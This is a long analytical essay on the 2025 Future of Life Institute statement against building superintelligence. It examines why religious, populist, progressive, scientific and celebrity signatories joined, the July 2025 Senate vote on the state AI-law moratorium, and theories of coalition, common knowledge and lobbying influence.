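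Moore was useful to FLI because of the people he knew. He had served on Trump's evangelical executive board during the first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, called Moore one of Trump's earliest supporters and took his signature as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right.

Some of the ministers had more everyday worries. Jeff Grenell, who trains pastors and signed the May letter, told Woolf that students should let AI write a sermon outline but not the manuscript. He feared that AI was replacing critical thought. This has little to do with superintelligence, but it is the problem with AI that pastors are most likely to encounter.

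In June 2025 Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a letter from the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders that included an imam at Duke University and the heads of a Mormon women's organisation. They wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to oppose a plan to stop states from regulating AI. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," they wrote. They were concerned about the dignity of work, the safety of children, workers subject to opaque algorithms, and power "in the hands of a few".

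Kim had written to Congress as part of an interfaith coalition, which did not mention superintelligence, but by October he was warning against a rush to build machines "we cannot control". His main argument was still that a race without clear moral limits would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering. Moore had instead written to Trump, as an ally, but he gave similar reasons in October.

### Catholics

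Benanti, the papal adviser, gave no reason in the release. Vatican texts show what his church was teaching at the time, though not why he signed.

In January 2025 the Vatican published a long text on AI, which Perrigo quotes. In it, the Vatican called it idolatry to put a human artefact in God's place, and warned that AI might prove more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. It also called AI "a pale reflection of humanity". These claims are compatible, because idolatry is a fault in the worshipper, and people can worship a machine that is much less capable than they believe.

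In 2024, Pope Francis had asked whether AI served the needs of humanity or enriched a few technological giants. Within weeks of his election, his successor, Leo XIV, spoke of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution. Moore and Rodriguez, both evangelicals, mentioned in their letter to Trump that Leo had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII was pope during the first industrial revolution.

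That June, several chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) asked Congress for AI regulation informed by ethical principles. Their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025) said that AI offered both opportunities and challenges. Their request is compatible with the statement but much milder. A Catholic could accept all of this teaching and still prefer regulation to a prohibition, so Benanti went further than his church had.

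### The populist right

The American right had been divided over Silicon Valley since the start of Trump's second term. Woolf describes a technology faction, with Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and a populist one that includes Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The two factions also disagreed about visas for foreign engineers. When Bannon attacked the AI companies, he was attacking rivals for influence over the president. That is a reason to read his warnings carefully, but it does not show that they were insincere.

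Bannon had discussed AI for months on his podcast, *War Room*. In June 2025 he spoke there of "the four horsemen of the apocalypse" and named Amodei, Musk and Altman, according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). Salon traced much of the right's concern to the "singularity", the point at which AI's self-improvement runs out of control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Bannon had also been warning Trump's supporters about job losses for more than a year.

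The programme's main critic of AI is Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* has a foreword by Bannon. The book is about transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits, for example by merging them with machines. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, told Woolf that building "a de facto God" is among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt. He thought it should disturb even an atheist.

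When Bannon spoke for himself, he mostly objected to who controlled AI. "I'm not against AI," he told Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. He was against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", meaning Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks, and he later added Hassabis. Different owners and strict laws could satisfy that objection, but not Allen's, because Allen considered it blasphemy to build a god at all.

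Bannon offered no explanation at the launch, and neither he nor Beck immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment. His nearest comment in time came two weeks later, in a broadcast on 6 November, when he called AI's "boy geniuses" incompetent outside a very narrow area of technology. "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," he said, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025). The remark fits his signature well, but he was also talking about the economy, so it doesn't establish why he signed.

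Beck's reasons are easier to follow because he explained them at length. In July 2025, after Musk's company released Grok 4, Beck warned of "the last year that we have before things get really weird" (The Blaze, *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins*, 2025). That year he also interviewed Tristan Harris about manipulative AI and the plan to leave AI regulation to Washington (Glenn Beck, *Is AI now UNCONTROLLABLE?*, 2025).

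Glenn Beck had Tegmark on his programme on the day of the release. In *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, Beck told listeners that he had signed alongside people with whom he disagreed on almost everything. He thought they had come together because losing control of the technology would be "the end of humanity". He said AI would become "a master and not a tool". He expected millions of jobs to change or disappear, and he feared that people who relied on AI would let their minds weaken and let it make their decisions. He also said that Altman believes he is creating God.

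Tegmark encouraged the last of these fears by quoting an old essay in which Altman wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He asked who had consulted the average listener about merging with machines, and Beck replied that nobody had.

Beck's main doubt was whether China would stop if America did. Tegmark answered that there are two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military power with tools they can control. In the other, which he called a suicide race, they compete to build something that would take power away from both China and America. He compared it to nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union avoided without trusting each other because each knew that it would be suicide and knew that the other knew. Beck concluded that China's leaders are "control freaks" who would not want a machine running their country. This argument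 works only if those leaders believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and Tegmark gave little evidence that they do. He cited a Chinese scientist whom the government had jailed for human cloning. Tegmark probably meant He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos and had not cloned anyone.

Beck does not object to AI in general. He told his audience that it is nothing to fear as long as "you are the master", and in a later Christmas broadcast he promised them the first offering from Glenn AI.

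### Progressives and human-rights figures

Robinson, the former Irish president, belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders. The group had earlier joined the Future of Life Institute in an open letter asking decision-makers to deal with existential threats. For her, the statement continued a series of appeals that included that letter and the red-lines call.

In her comment she wrote, without explaining how, that the pursuit of superintelligence "threatens to undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". She mentioned inequality, but as a problem that AI might help to tackle, along with human rights and the protection of the planet. She wanted "human-centred AI that serves dignity and justice". She probably feared that superintelligence would leave people without the standing on which human rights depend, though that goes a little beyond her words.

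Progressive organisations in the United States had focused more on laws about existing AI. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that civil-rights and consumer groups sent to Congress on 19 May, opposed what it called a sweeping moratorium on state laws and defended protections for people already affected by AI. Anyone who came to the October statement from that work had to shift their focus further than Robinson did, because they had been dealing with harms that had already happened and the statement was about a machine that did not exist.

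### Artists and the Sussexes

Gordon-Levitt objected to AI products. He accepted AI tools for medicine and national security, but asked whether AI also needs to imitate humans, "groom our kids", turn people into "slop junkies" (slop is low-quality machine-made content) and earn money from advertising. He claimed that this is what the big companies mean by superintelligence.

The preamble means something else. A chatbot can flatter children and sell advertising without outperforming anyone at anything, so a prohibition on superintelligence would leave it on the market. He could have argued that such products pay for the companies' research, making the two a single business, but he did not. His comment shows how much a signatory's reason could differ from the text.

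Fry and Harari wrote about superintelligence itself. Fry called it "a frontier too far" and thought people could have the best of AI without it. Harari expected it to break the "operating system of human civilization". Neither they nor Gordon-Levitt mentioned artists' livelihoods, although performers have an obvious stake in machines that imitate them.

Prince Harry and Meghan came to the subject through their work on the harms of social media. In 2024 their foundation, Archewell, started a support network for parents whose children had been harmed online. Harry wrote for the release that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it", and that the test of progress is how wisely people steer. Most of this could also be said of phones. His closing point, that there is "no second chance", is closer to the scientists' argument. Parents and lawmakers can correct a bad app after they see the damage,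 but they might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence. Meghan signed but did not comment in the release.

### The Senate vote of 1 July 2025

Some of these groups had already worked on the same side that summer, in a dispute over whether states could regulate AI. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea in 2024, and Ted Cruz of Texas took it up in the Senate. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. According to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, the moratorium's supporters included technology companies, venture capitalists, Sacks and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

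In the Senate, the sponsors tied the moratorium to federal money, so a state with AI laws could lose broadband funds. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, said $42 billion was at stake, while Nguyen describes a fund of $500 million.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents of the AI moratorium. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) adds faith groups, labour unions and more than 100 groups that advocate for consumers and children. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that parents whose children had died as a result of online harms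 also appealed to lawmakers. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the bill in the House without knowing it contained the moratorium.

On the last weekend of June, the moratorium still looked likely to pass. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed it, agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. The deal collapsed within a day. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night suggesting that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and that advocacy groups passed the analysis on to the Senate leadership.

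On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, asked Bannon for the first hour of *War Room*. They spent the day telling listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she withdrew, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. That evening Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at 4:24 on Tuesday morning, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

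The tally exaggerates how much the senators agreed, since a few hours earlier the majority for striking the moratorium had been about one vote. By Nguyen's count, three Republicans and a united Democratic side made fifty votes, and Susan Collins of Maine then joined them. Once the moratorium was probably lost and Trump had not spoken up for it, the other Republicans had little reason to go on record in its favour, and even Cruz voted to strike his own proposal.

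Bannon claimed the victory, and several Republican staffers and technology lobbyists credited him and Davis. So did Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer, who told Nguyen that it "basically went down" as the two men described. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Cruz blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors. Bannon's calls probably mattered, but so did weeks of work by state officials and Sunday night's legal analysis. The sources don't show how much each contributed.

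Of the later signatories, Bannon clearly took part on the air and Kim through the faith leaders' letter. Van Beek's comment shows that by July he had noticed the effect Bannon's audience could have on Republican senators, so FLI had a practical reason to want Bannon's name in October.

Fear of superintelligence did little to bring this alliance together. Conservatives told AP about states' rights, child safety, and their anger at social media companies, which they believed had stifled speech during the pandemic. On the forum LessWrong, the post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* welcomed the outcome but complained that Blackburn was focusing on "the wrong threats", such as child safety. The vote is good evidence that these camps could defeat the AI companies together, but not that they would agree to prohibit anything.

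### Which fears recur

Loss of control is the fear most groups mention. Moore, Kim, Wolfsthal, Fry and Beck all wrote or spoke of machines that people cannot control, and misalignment, which Bengio raised, is a technical name for much the same worry. FLI's own material also gives this fear the most prominence, so its frequency in the release may partly reflect FLI's influence.

Distrust of the companies is nearly as common, and most of the evidence for it predates the statement. Bannon, Pope Francis and the faith leaders in Kim's coalition had all objected to the power of a few large firms, and Gordon-Levitt did so when he signed. FLI's preamble does not list that power among the harms, although "disempowerment" could cover it. Gordon-Levitt, Kim's coalition and the Sussexes also share a worry about children. Bannon, Beck and the churches are concerned about job losses, which no scientist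 or security official in the release mentioned.

Religious objections came from both the church and the right. The Vatican warned about idolatry, and Allen's charge of blasphemy and Beck's remark about Altman creating God were similar. Scientists and progressives gave no religious reasons. Only Gordon-Levitt raised concerns about advertising.

| Group | Main fear | Reason given on signing |
|---|---|---|
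| AI scientists | Losing control of AI, and human extinction | Russell: developers themselves admit a significant chance of extinction. Bengio: AI must be incapable of harming people, and the public needs a stronger say. Hinton: none in the release |
| Security officials | A lethal technology that escapes human control | Wolfsthal: nobody should unleash it before knowing it can be contained. Beall: prudence, and the danger of hubris. Mullen and Rice: none in the release |
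| Evangelicals | Machines that supersede people, whom God made in his image | Moore: superintelligence is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. Kim: a race without moral limits would spoil AI's benefits |
| Catholics | Idolatry, and harm to human dignity and labour (from Vatican texts) | Benanti: none in the release |
| Populist right | Silicon Valley's power, lost jobs, merging with machines | Beck: AI would become a master and not a tool. Bannon: none at the launch |
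| Human-rights figures | Damage to dignity and justice | Robinson: superintelligence threatens the foundations of common humanity |
| Artists and writers | Imitation of people, harm to children, a power beyond understanding | Gordon-Levitt: most people don't want what the companies are selling. Fry and Harari: people can have AI's benefits without superintelligence |
| The Sussexes | Harm to children online (from their earlier campaign) | Harry: AI should serve humanity, not replace it. Meghan: none in the release |

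## How people who disagree could sign the same sentence

Moore signed because he thinks it immoral to create superintelligent machines, and Russell because the developers themselves admit a risk of extinction. Each could sign without sharing the other's reason. There are four plausible explanations for how such people signed the same sentence: they agreed on an action and left the reasons open, they wanted others to see them agreeing, they had a common opponent in the AI companies, or signing demanded little of them. All four could be true, but they do not all explain the same thing. The last can explain why signing was easy, for instance, but not why people chose this sentence over the many others they could have signed.

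### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in legal disputes reach decisions despite disagreeing about fundamental principles. They agree on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper theory. When they cannot agree on an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. For example, two judges may disagree about the purpose of free speech but agree that a city was wrong to forbid a certain march. Sunstein thought this habit made societies more stable and let diverse people show each other respect.

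Most of what is known about the signatories fits his description. They agreed on a result, that nobody should build superintelligence for now. Many also shared a narrow reason, that nobody yet knows how to control such a machine. They did not have to settle whether God gave humans a special place on Earth, or whether the companies are a bigger problem than the technology.

Sunstein's later essay, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), distinguished agreements on abstractions, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. The statement combines both. A prohibition on developing superintelligence is fairly particular, but "safely", "broad" and "strong" are abstractions that signatories can accept because each interprets them differently. The signatories therefore agree more firmly on prohibiting development now than on when to lift the prohibition.

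In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a democracy could stay stable for generations when its citizens hold opposing religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, and when only an oppressive state could make them share one. He answered that followers of the different doctrines might all affirm, on moral grounds, the same conception of justice for society's main institutions. He called this an overlapping consensus and contrasted it with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that rests on individual or group interests and lasts only while circumstances happen to favour it.

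Sunstein's idea fits the statement better than overlapping consensus or modus vivendi, because it requires only that people agree on what to do. An overlapping consensus is agreement on a conception of justice, whereas the statement is a rule about one technology. Rawls also wanted citizens to justify their institutions to one another with reasons that all of them recognise as valid, and the signatories have few such reasons. Russell can reject Moore's moral objection and still sign, and Gordon-Levitt's complaint about advertising has little to do with Wolfsthal's fear of a lethal machine. The statement is also more than a modus vivendi, since several signatories gave moral reasons and there is no sign that anyone signed in exchange for a concession.

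The coalition does share a belief that might grow into something closer to what Rawls had in mind, which is that people should govern machines and not the reverse. Beck, Kim and Wolfsthal all expressed some version of it. To turn it into a conception of justice, the coalition would have to agree on who may own powerful AI and who decides how to use it, and the thirty-word statement doesn't address either question.

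Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wrote about two groups of scholars, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with much more capable future systems. They proposed that the groups cooperate on policies both wanted, such as rules for military AI, where FLI had already worked in a coalition with activists and lawyers. They argued that people should set aside a theoretical disagreement when it looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent.

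The signatories' disagreements are intractable, since no debate will soon settle what God intended for humanity. It is easier to dispute how urgent the problem is. Someone who expects superintelligence in five years has good reason to skip the argument about principles, while someone who expects it in fifty has time for it. Stix and Maas admitted that their proposal assumed an urgency that others might contest.

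Their historical examples are only partly encouraging for the coalition. They credit incompletely theorized agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, which is a real precedent for cooperation across deep differences. They also describe how scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. That success might encourage a coalition against a single technology. But the scientists also shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked and persuaded officials to adopt it, while Bannon, Rice and Benanti have no common theory.

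Stix and Maas also warned that people who settle early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them to a better one. People may also agree only on vague principles, which Stix and Maas considered the worst of both worlds because it discourages open debate without producing a usable policy. They considered a certification scheme with named safety tests concrete enough, but not a call for developers to "ensure responsible AI development". FLI's sentence is somewhere between the two, since it identifies an act to prohibit but no tests, and critics soon attacked it as too vague.

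The third danger is that the agreement may be brittle. If nobody has worked out where it ends, it can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. At least one such question is foreseeable here.

### "Not yet" and "never"

In Hardin's press release, Bengio described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Fry called superintelligence "a power that we could neither understand nor control". Bengio saw a prohibition as a way to give researchers time to make the technology safe, but Fry saw it as a way to stop people from building something they should never build.

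Today, both positions require stopping anyone from building superintelligence. The table shows where the two men would probably disagree. This is an inference from two short comments, since neither man addressed these cases.

| Situation | Bengio: "not yet" | Fry: "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists do not agree that it is safe | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Scientists agree that it is safe, but the public is against it | Prohibit, because he wants the public to have a stronger say | Prohibit |
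| Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it | Allow | Prohibit |

Fry can sign without contradicting himself because he expects that nobody will ever meet the safety condition. If scientists announced that they had met it, he would presumably reply that they were mistaken, or that what they had built was not superintelligence.

In practice, the two men might disagree as soon as someone drafts a bill, much sooner than the last row of the table suggests. Bengio's position gives governments a reason to pay for research into safe superintelligence while the prohibition lasts. A person who thinks control is impossible would see that research as a waste of money, or as a way for companies to get permission eventually. The two positions also require different laws, because only a temporary prohibition needs a procedure for lifting it, such as a panel, a test or a vote.

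Other signatories lean toward "not yet" or "never". Russell's request for adequate safety measures is a "not yet". Moore's "immoral" is closer to "never", as is Harari's view that superintelligence is unnecessary. Pollsters have found both positions among ordinary Americans too. Someone who thinks a proof of safety is decades away can reasonably leave this disagreement to a later generation, but the signatories who expect rapid progress in safety research cannot.

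### Common knowledge

People could agree because the statement left their reasons open. The Future of Life Institute made its list public to create common knowledge, in which people know a fact, know that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Michael Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explained why the extra layers matter in coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. For example, people may want to join a protest only if the crowd will be big enough to make arrests unlikely. Besides hearing about the protest themselves, they have to know that others have heard about it and that those others expect more people to come.

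His model of four people can also apply to politicians. Suppose that four senators all privately want to prohibit superintelligence. Each will speak up only if at least two of the others do, because colleagues could dismiss one or two senators as cranks. If they never discuss the subject, each knows only her own opinion and all four stay silent.

Now suppose that they sit around a square table and each confides in only the two senators beside her. Adams talks to Baker and Diaz, so she knows that at least three senators support a prohibition, which is enough. But she cannot be sure that Baker will speak, because she doesn't know what Clark, Baker's other neighbour, thinks. If Clark opposed a prohibition, Baker would know of only two supporters and would keep quiet. Adams cannot rely on Diaz either, for the same reason, so she says nothing. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody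 speaks, even though all four know that there is enough support.

The result changes if Adams, Baker and Clark all confide in one another and Diaz talks only to Adams. There are still four conversations, but each of the first three now knows that the other two have also talked to each other, and so knows that they know there is enough support. Those three speak, while Diaz, who knows of just one ally, stays silent. All four would have spoken if they had put their names on a public list instead.

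Real politicians differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or proportion a person's threshold, and called people with a threshold of zero "instigators" because they act even when no one else does. In a scaled-down version of his best-known example, ten senators have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks unprompted, the second follows her, and so on until all ten have spoken. If a senator with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, the instigator speaks and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers drops from ten to one. A reporter counting speeches would wrongly conclude that the second group of senators was far more hostile to a prohibition than the first.

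In an earlier paper on a similar model, Chwe concluded that such bandwagon models exaggerate how fragile collective action is. People in his model can tell each other their thresholds beforehand, so they do not need to watch one another act in turn. Senators can also talk beforehand, though they may not want to admit an unpopular opinion even in private.

The Senate's July 2025 vote on the state-law moratorium looks like threshold behaviour, because most Republicans joined the majority only once the outcome was clear.

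FLI's list had no confirmed signature from a serving member of Congress, so, unlike the list in the example, it could not show senators what their colleagues thought. It did show a Republican senator that Bannon, Beck and Mullen wanted a prohibition. A senator who was afraid of right-wing broadcasters now had some reason to think that two of them would not attack her for speaking, and this may have lowered some senators' thresholds for doing so.

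What became common knowledge is also less clear than it seems. According to the preamble, the signatories "oppose a rush to superintelligence", which is weaker than wanting to prohibit it. Chwe pointed out that common knowledge depends on people knowing how others understand a message, as well as knowing that they received it. Gordon-Levitt took "superintelligence" to mean chatbots and advertising. Everyone could see that he had signed, but someone who read only the list would probably have misunderstood what he opposed.

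Chwe's work also suggests why FLI wanted celebrities. He studied what companies paid for advertising on American network television, comparing products that people buy partly because others do, such as popular beers, with products for which this matters less. Makers of the first kind paid about $1.17 more per thousand households, or around 20 percent, after he allowed for differences in the audience. They favoured popular programmes, he argues, because viewers know that many others are watching. He warned that beer and other products aimed at men dominated his sample. If he is right, a headline about Prince Harry helps FLI more than reaching the same number of readers one at a time, because people who see the headline assume that many others have seen it too. The forty-thousandth signature from a member of the public does almost nothing to create that assumption.

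The mixture of camps has a similar value. Chwe found that close-knit groups, in which a person's friends also know each other, are good at forming common knowledge among themselves, while looser acquaintances are better at spreading news widely. Evangelical leaders and AI researchers could each share their worries with colleagues, but they had less opportunity to learn about each other's worries until a public list provided it. The drawback is that a coalition can include too few people from each camp. One papal adviser and one retired admiral may each be isolated among colleagues who have not said what they think.

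### A shared opponent

In the release by Hardin, Aguirre said that AI corporations were on a path "wildly out of step" with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right. He described the coalition as three very different groups opposed to one industry. Many signatories already distrusted the companies, which probably made it easier for them to overlook each other's politics.

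This explanation seems incomplete, though. People who mainly wanted to weaken large AI companies could have called for breaking them up, taxing them or making them pay for the harm they cause, but the statement calls for none of these. Its proposed ban on building superintelligence would apply equally to government laboratories, universities and OpenAI, and companies could continue to sell everything they sell now.

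The explanation also fits some signatories much better than others. Bengio and Fry did not mention corporate power in their comments. Branson and Wozniak made their fortunes in business, and some signatories work for the companies in question. The two motives would lead to different reactions if the US government took over the leading laboratories and continued the work itself. Bannon's objection to "four people" controlling AI would lose much of its force, but Wolfsthal would be as worried as before about a machine that could escape human control. The coalition could break up if only a shared opponent held it together, but it would lose fewer members if they also feared the machine.

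Dislike of the companies may explain the statement's timing better than its content. Conservatives and progressives had just gained some practice in opposing the industry together during the fight over the moratorium. They often preferred different remedies, but a prohibition on a product that did not yet exist was one of the few demands they could share without choosing between those remedies.

A more suspicious version of the argument draws on what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought many regulations had both kinds of support. His idea raises the question of whether any of the statement's signatories stand to gain from a prohibition.

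The leading AI companies would be the obvious bootleggers if regulation protected them from newcomers. That suspicion was reasonable in 2023, when their chief executives signed the extinction statement. It fits the 2025 statement poorly, because those executives refused to sign it and a prohibition would stop them from building the product they say they want to build. Musk, FLI's first big donor, did not sign either, and a prohibition would bind his AI company too.

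A company behind the leaders has more to gain, since a limit on the most advanced systems would give it time to catch up. The suspicion of self-interest could therefore apply to the AI executives Mostaque and Zhang. But such a company might prefer a limit near today's best models, because a prohibition that starts at superintelligence would let the leaders keep advancing, possibly for years.

Other signatories might gain in smaller ways. Safety researchers would become more important, and probably better funded, if governments made lifting a prohibition depend on their findings. Bannon would gain some advantage over his rivals in Trump's circle. Beck's own AI product is a tool the prohibition would not cover, so his signature has little effect on it. FLI gains subscribers and attention. None of this shows why anyone signed. Even if some signatories profit, that has no bearing on whether superintelligence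 is dangerous, just as the bootleggers' income had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drink.

### The low cost of signing

The signatories did not promise money, votes or further work, and they can change their minds without breaking an agreement. This surely made it easier for people who disagree to sign. Bannon and Rice would have found it much harder to run an organisation together, because they would have had to agree on whom to hire and which politicians to support.

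The statement was easy to sign, which removed an obstacle but gave no one a reason to sign. The 2023 pause letter was just as easy to sign, yet it attracted few people whom a Republican White House would have listened to. Something else must therefore have changed by 2025. The most likely explanations are the shorter text, the politics of the time and FLI's recruiting.

Signing was also riskier for some people than for others. An actor risks little by opposing superintelligence, but an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind who signs is publicly opposing what may be their employer's main project. Beck explained his unlikely allies to his listeners, which suggests that he saw some risk to his reputation. Altman would have taken a very large risk by signing, because investors and staff would have asked why his company was still pursuing superintelligence. These differences help to explain who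 is missing from the list, and they make the employees' signatures better evidence of conviction than the actors'.

Because signing takes so little effort, the list is also a weaker source of common knowledge. In Chwe's example, people tell each other truthfully how much company they need before they act. Someone who signs a free petition may be willing to campaign for years or may soon forget it. A senator who reads the list learns that hundreds of prominent people were willing to add their names, but not how many of them would defend her if she proposed a law. She would have learned more if FLI had asked signatories for a donation or a commitment to lobby, but the list would have been much shorter.

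### Whether unlikely alliances carry weight

Political scientists have studied whether diverse coalitions influence governments, mostly by looking at organisations that lobby on particular bills and regulations. Geoff Lorenz of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln described one such study in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He used records of interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He looked at which bills committees chose to consider, because most bills go no further than a committee.

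Bills had a better chance when their supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions tended to do worse than smaller ones when other things were equal, and campaign contributions from the groups on each side made no measurable difference. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can pass, so they take a diverse coalition as a sign that many kinds of legislator will support a bill. He also cites a book by Robin Phinney, who argued that diversity makes a coalition's message more persuasive.

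Lorenz illustrated his finding with two Republican bills from Trump's first term. The bill to repeal Obama's health-care law failed, and its opponents were much more diverse than its supporters. The tax cuts passed although more organisations opposed them than supported them, and their supporters were more diverse than their opponents. Two examples prove little, and Republicans had other reasons to find tax cuts easier to pass. Even the larger study leaves some doubt about cause and effect, because organisations may prefer to support bills that already look likely to succeed.

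LegBranch explains that the pattern was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, because a bill then needs support from both parties. In October 2025 Republicans held the White House and both chambers. If the finding applies to FLI's coalition at all, the coalition appeared when its breadth was less useful than usual.

Federal agencies also seem to respond to some kinds of diversity. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined comments that organisations had jointly submitted on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that contained different types of organisation, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. This finding counts against FLI's emphasis on the political distance between its signatories. But members of Congress might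 care more about a bipartisan list than agency officials do, because officials do not need votes from both parties to issue a rule.

Cooperation alone may not achieve much. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* covers groups that represented women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor between 2004 and 2014. Working in a coalition was not in itself associated with greater influence for these groups, but organisational diversity and money were. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at federal agencies, found little evidence that they made lobbying more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress, but those members sided disproportionately with private interests such as business. A large number of public signatures is therefore unlikely to move officials by itself.

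Much of this research does not carry over to an open letter. The coalitions in these studies supported or opposed a specific bill or rule that a chair or an official could act on. FLI's sentence gave Congress no bill to consider. The researchers also counted organisations, which have staff, members and often a Washington office, and can return to the same legislator month after month. Mullen and Benanti signed as individuals. Lorenz argued that diverse coalitions have influence partly because their members are connected to many legislators' districts, and a list of famous people has few such connections.

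Research on endorsements is closer to FLI's case in one respect, since an endorsement, like a signature, is only a public statement of support. The economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight studied newspaper endorsements in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. Readers became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but they apparently discounted endorsements they could have predicted from the newspaper's usual politics. An endorsement of the Democrat persuaded fewer readers when it came from a left-leaning newspaper than when it came from a neutral or right-leaning one. Endorsements of the Republican were likewise less persuasive when they came from right-leaning newspapers.

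By that standard, few of the statement's famous signatures should be very persuasive. Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI for years, and Bannon had attacked the AI companies for months. Seeing Bannon and Rice on one list was surprising, but that is different from seeing either of them contradict a known position. Bannon's name could still reassure conservatives that the cause was not left-wing, but Chiang and Knight did not test that effect. The voters in their study also had to choose between two candidates on a fixed date, whereas readers of the statement did not have to decide anything. The signatures closest to a surprising endorsement came from researchers at the AI companies, who spoke against their employers' plans. They received much less attention in the launch coverage than Prince Harry did.

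## The critics' objections and the replies, October to December 2025

Dean Ball criticised the statement in more detail than most. He had helped write the White House's July plan for winning the AI race, and by October he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Within days of the release he called the statement counterproductive and silly on the social network X, where the blogger Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo and Tegmark replied to him. He and Tegmark continued the argument in November in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Ball has since gone to work for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

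### Whether a law could define superintelligence

Ball argued that a prohibition would have to be a law, and that a law has to define what it forbids. He doubted that anyone could define superintelligence without also banning useful systems. He asked listeners to imagine an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, made a century of scientific progress in five or ten years, sped up AI research, and was better than any person at legal reasoning and coding. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the risks Tegmark feared, but he thought a frightened legislature might ban it anyway. He said that lawmakers, with GPT-5 already on the market, would allow GPT-6 and then decide that GPT-7 was too scary.

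Ball's imagined system would fall outside the preamble's definition if it were weak at enough other tasks, but a regulator who had to judge this during training would probably treat the system as covered if in doubt.

Ball also thought the concept of superintelligence needed updating. He traced it to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and borrowed a comparison from Amodei, in which "driving to Chicago" describes a trip well enough until the driver nears the city and needs a street and a house number. The July plan did not mention superintelligence or AGI. Tegmark praised the omission because it showed how much people could do with AI tools alone. Ball said the plan left the terms out because it had many authors, who could not be sure they meant the same thing by them.

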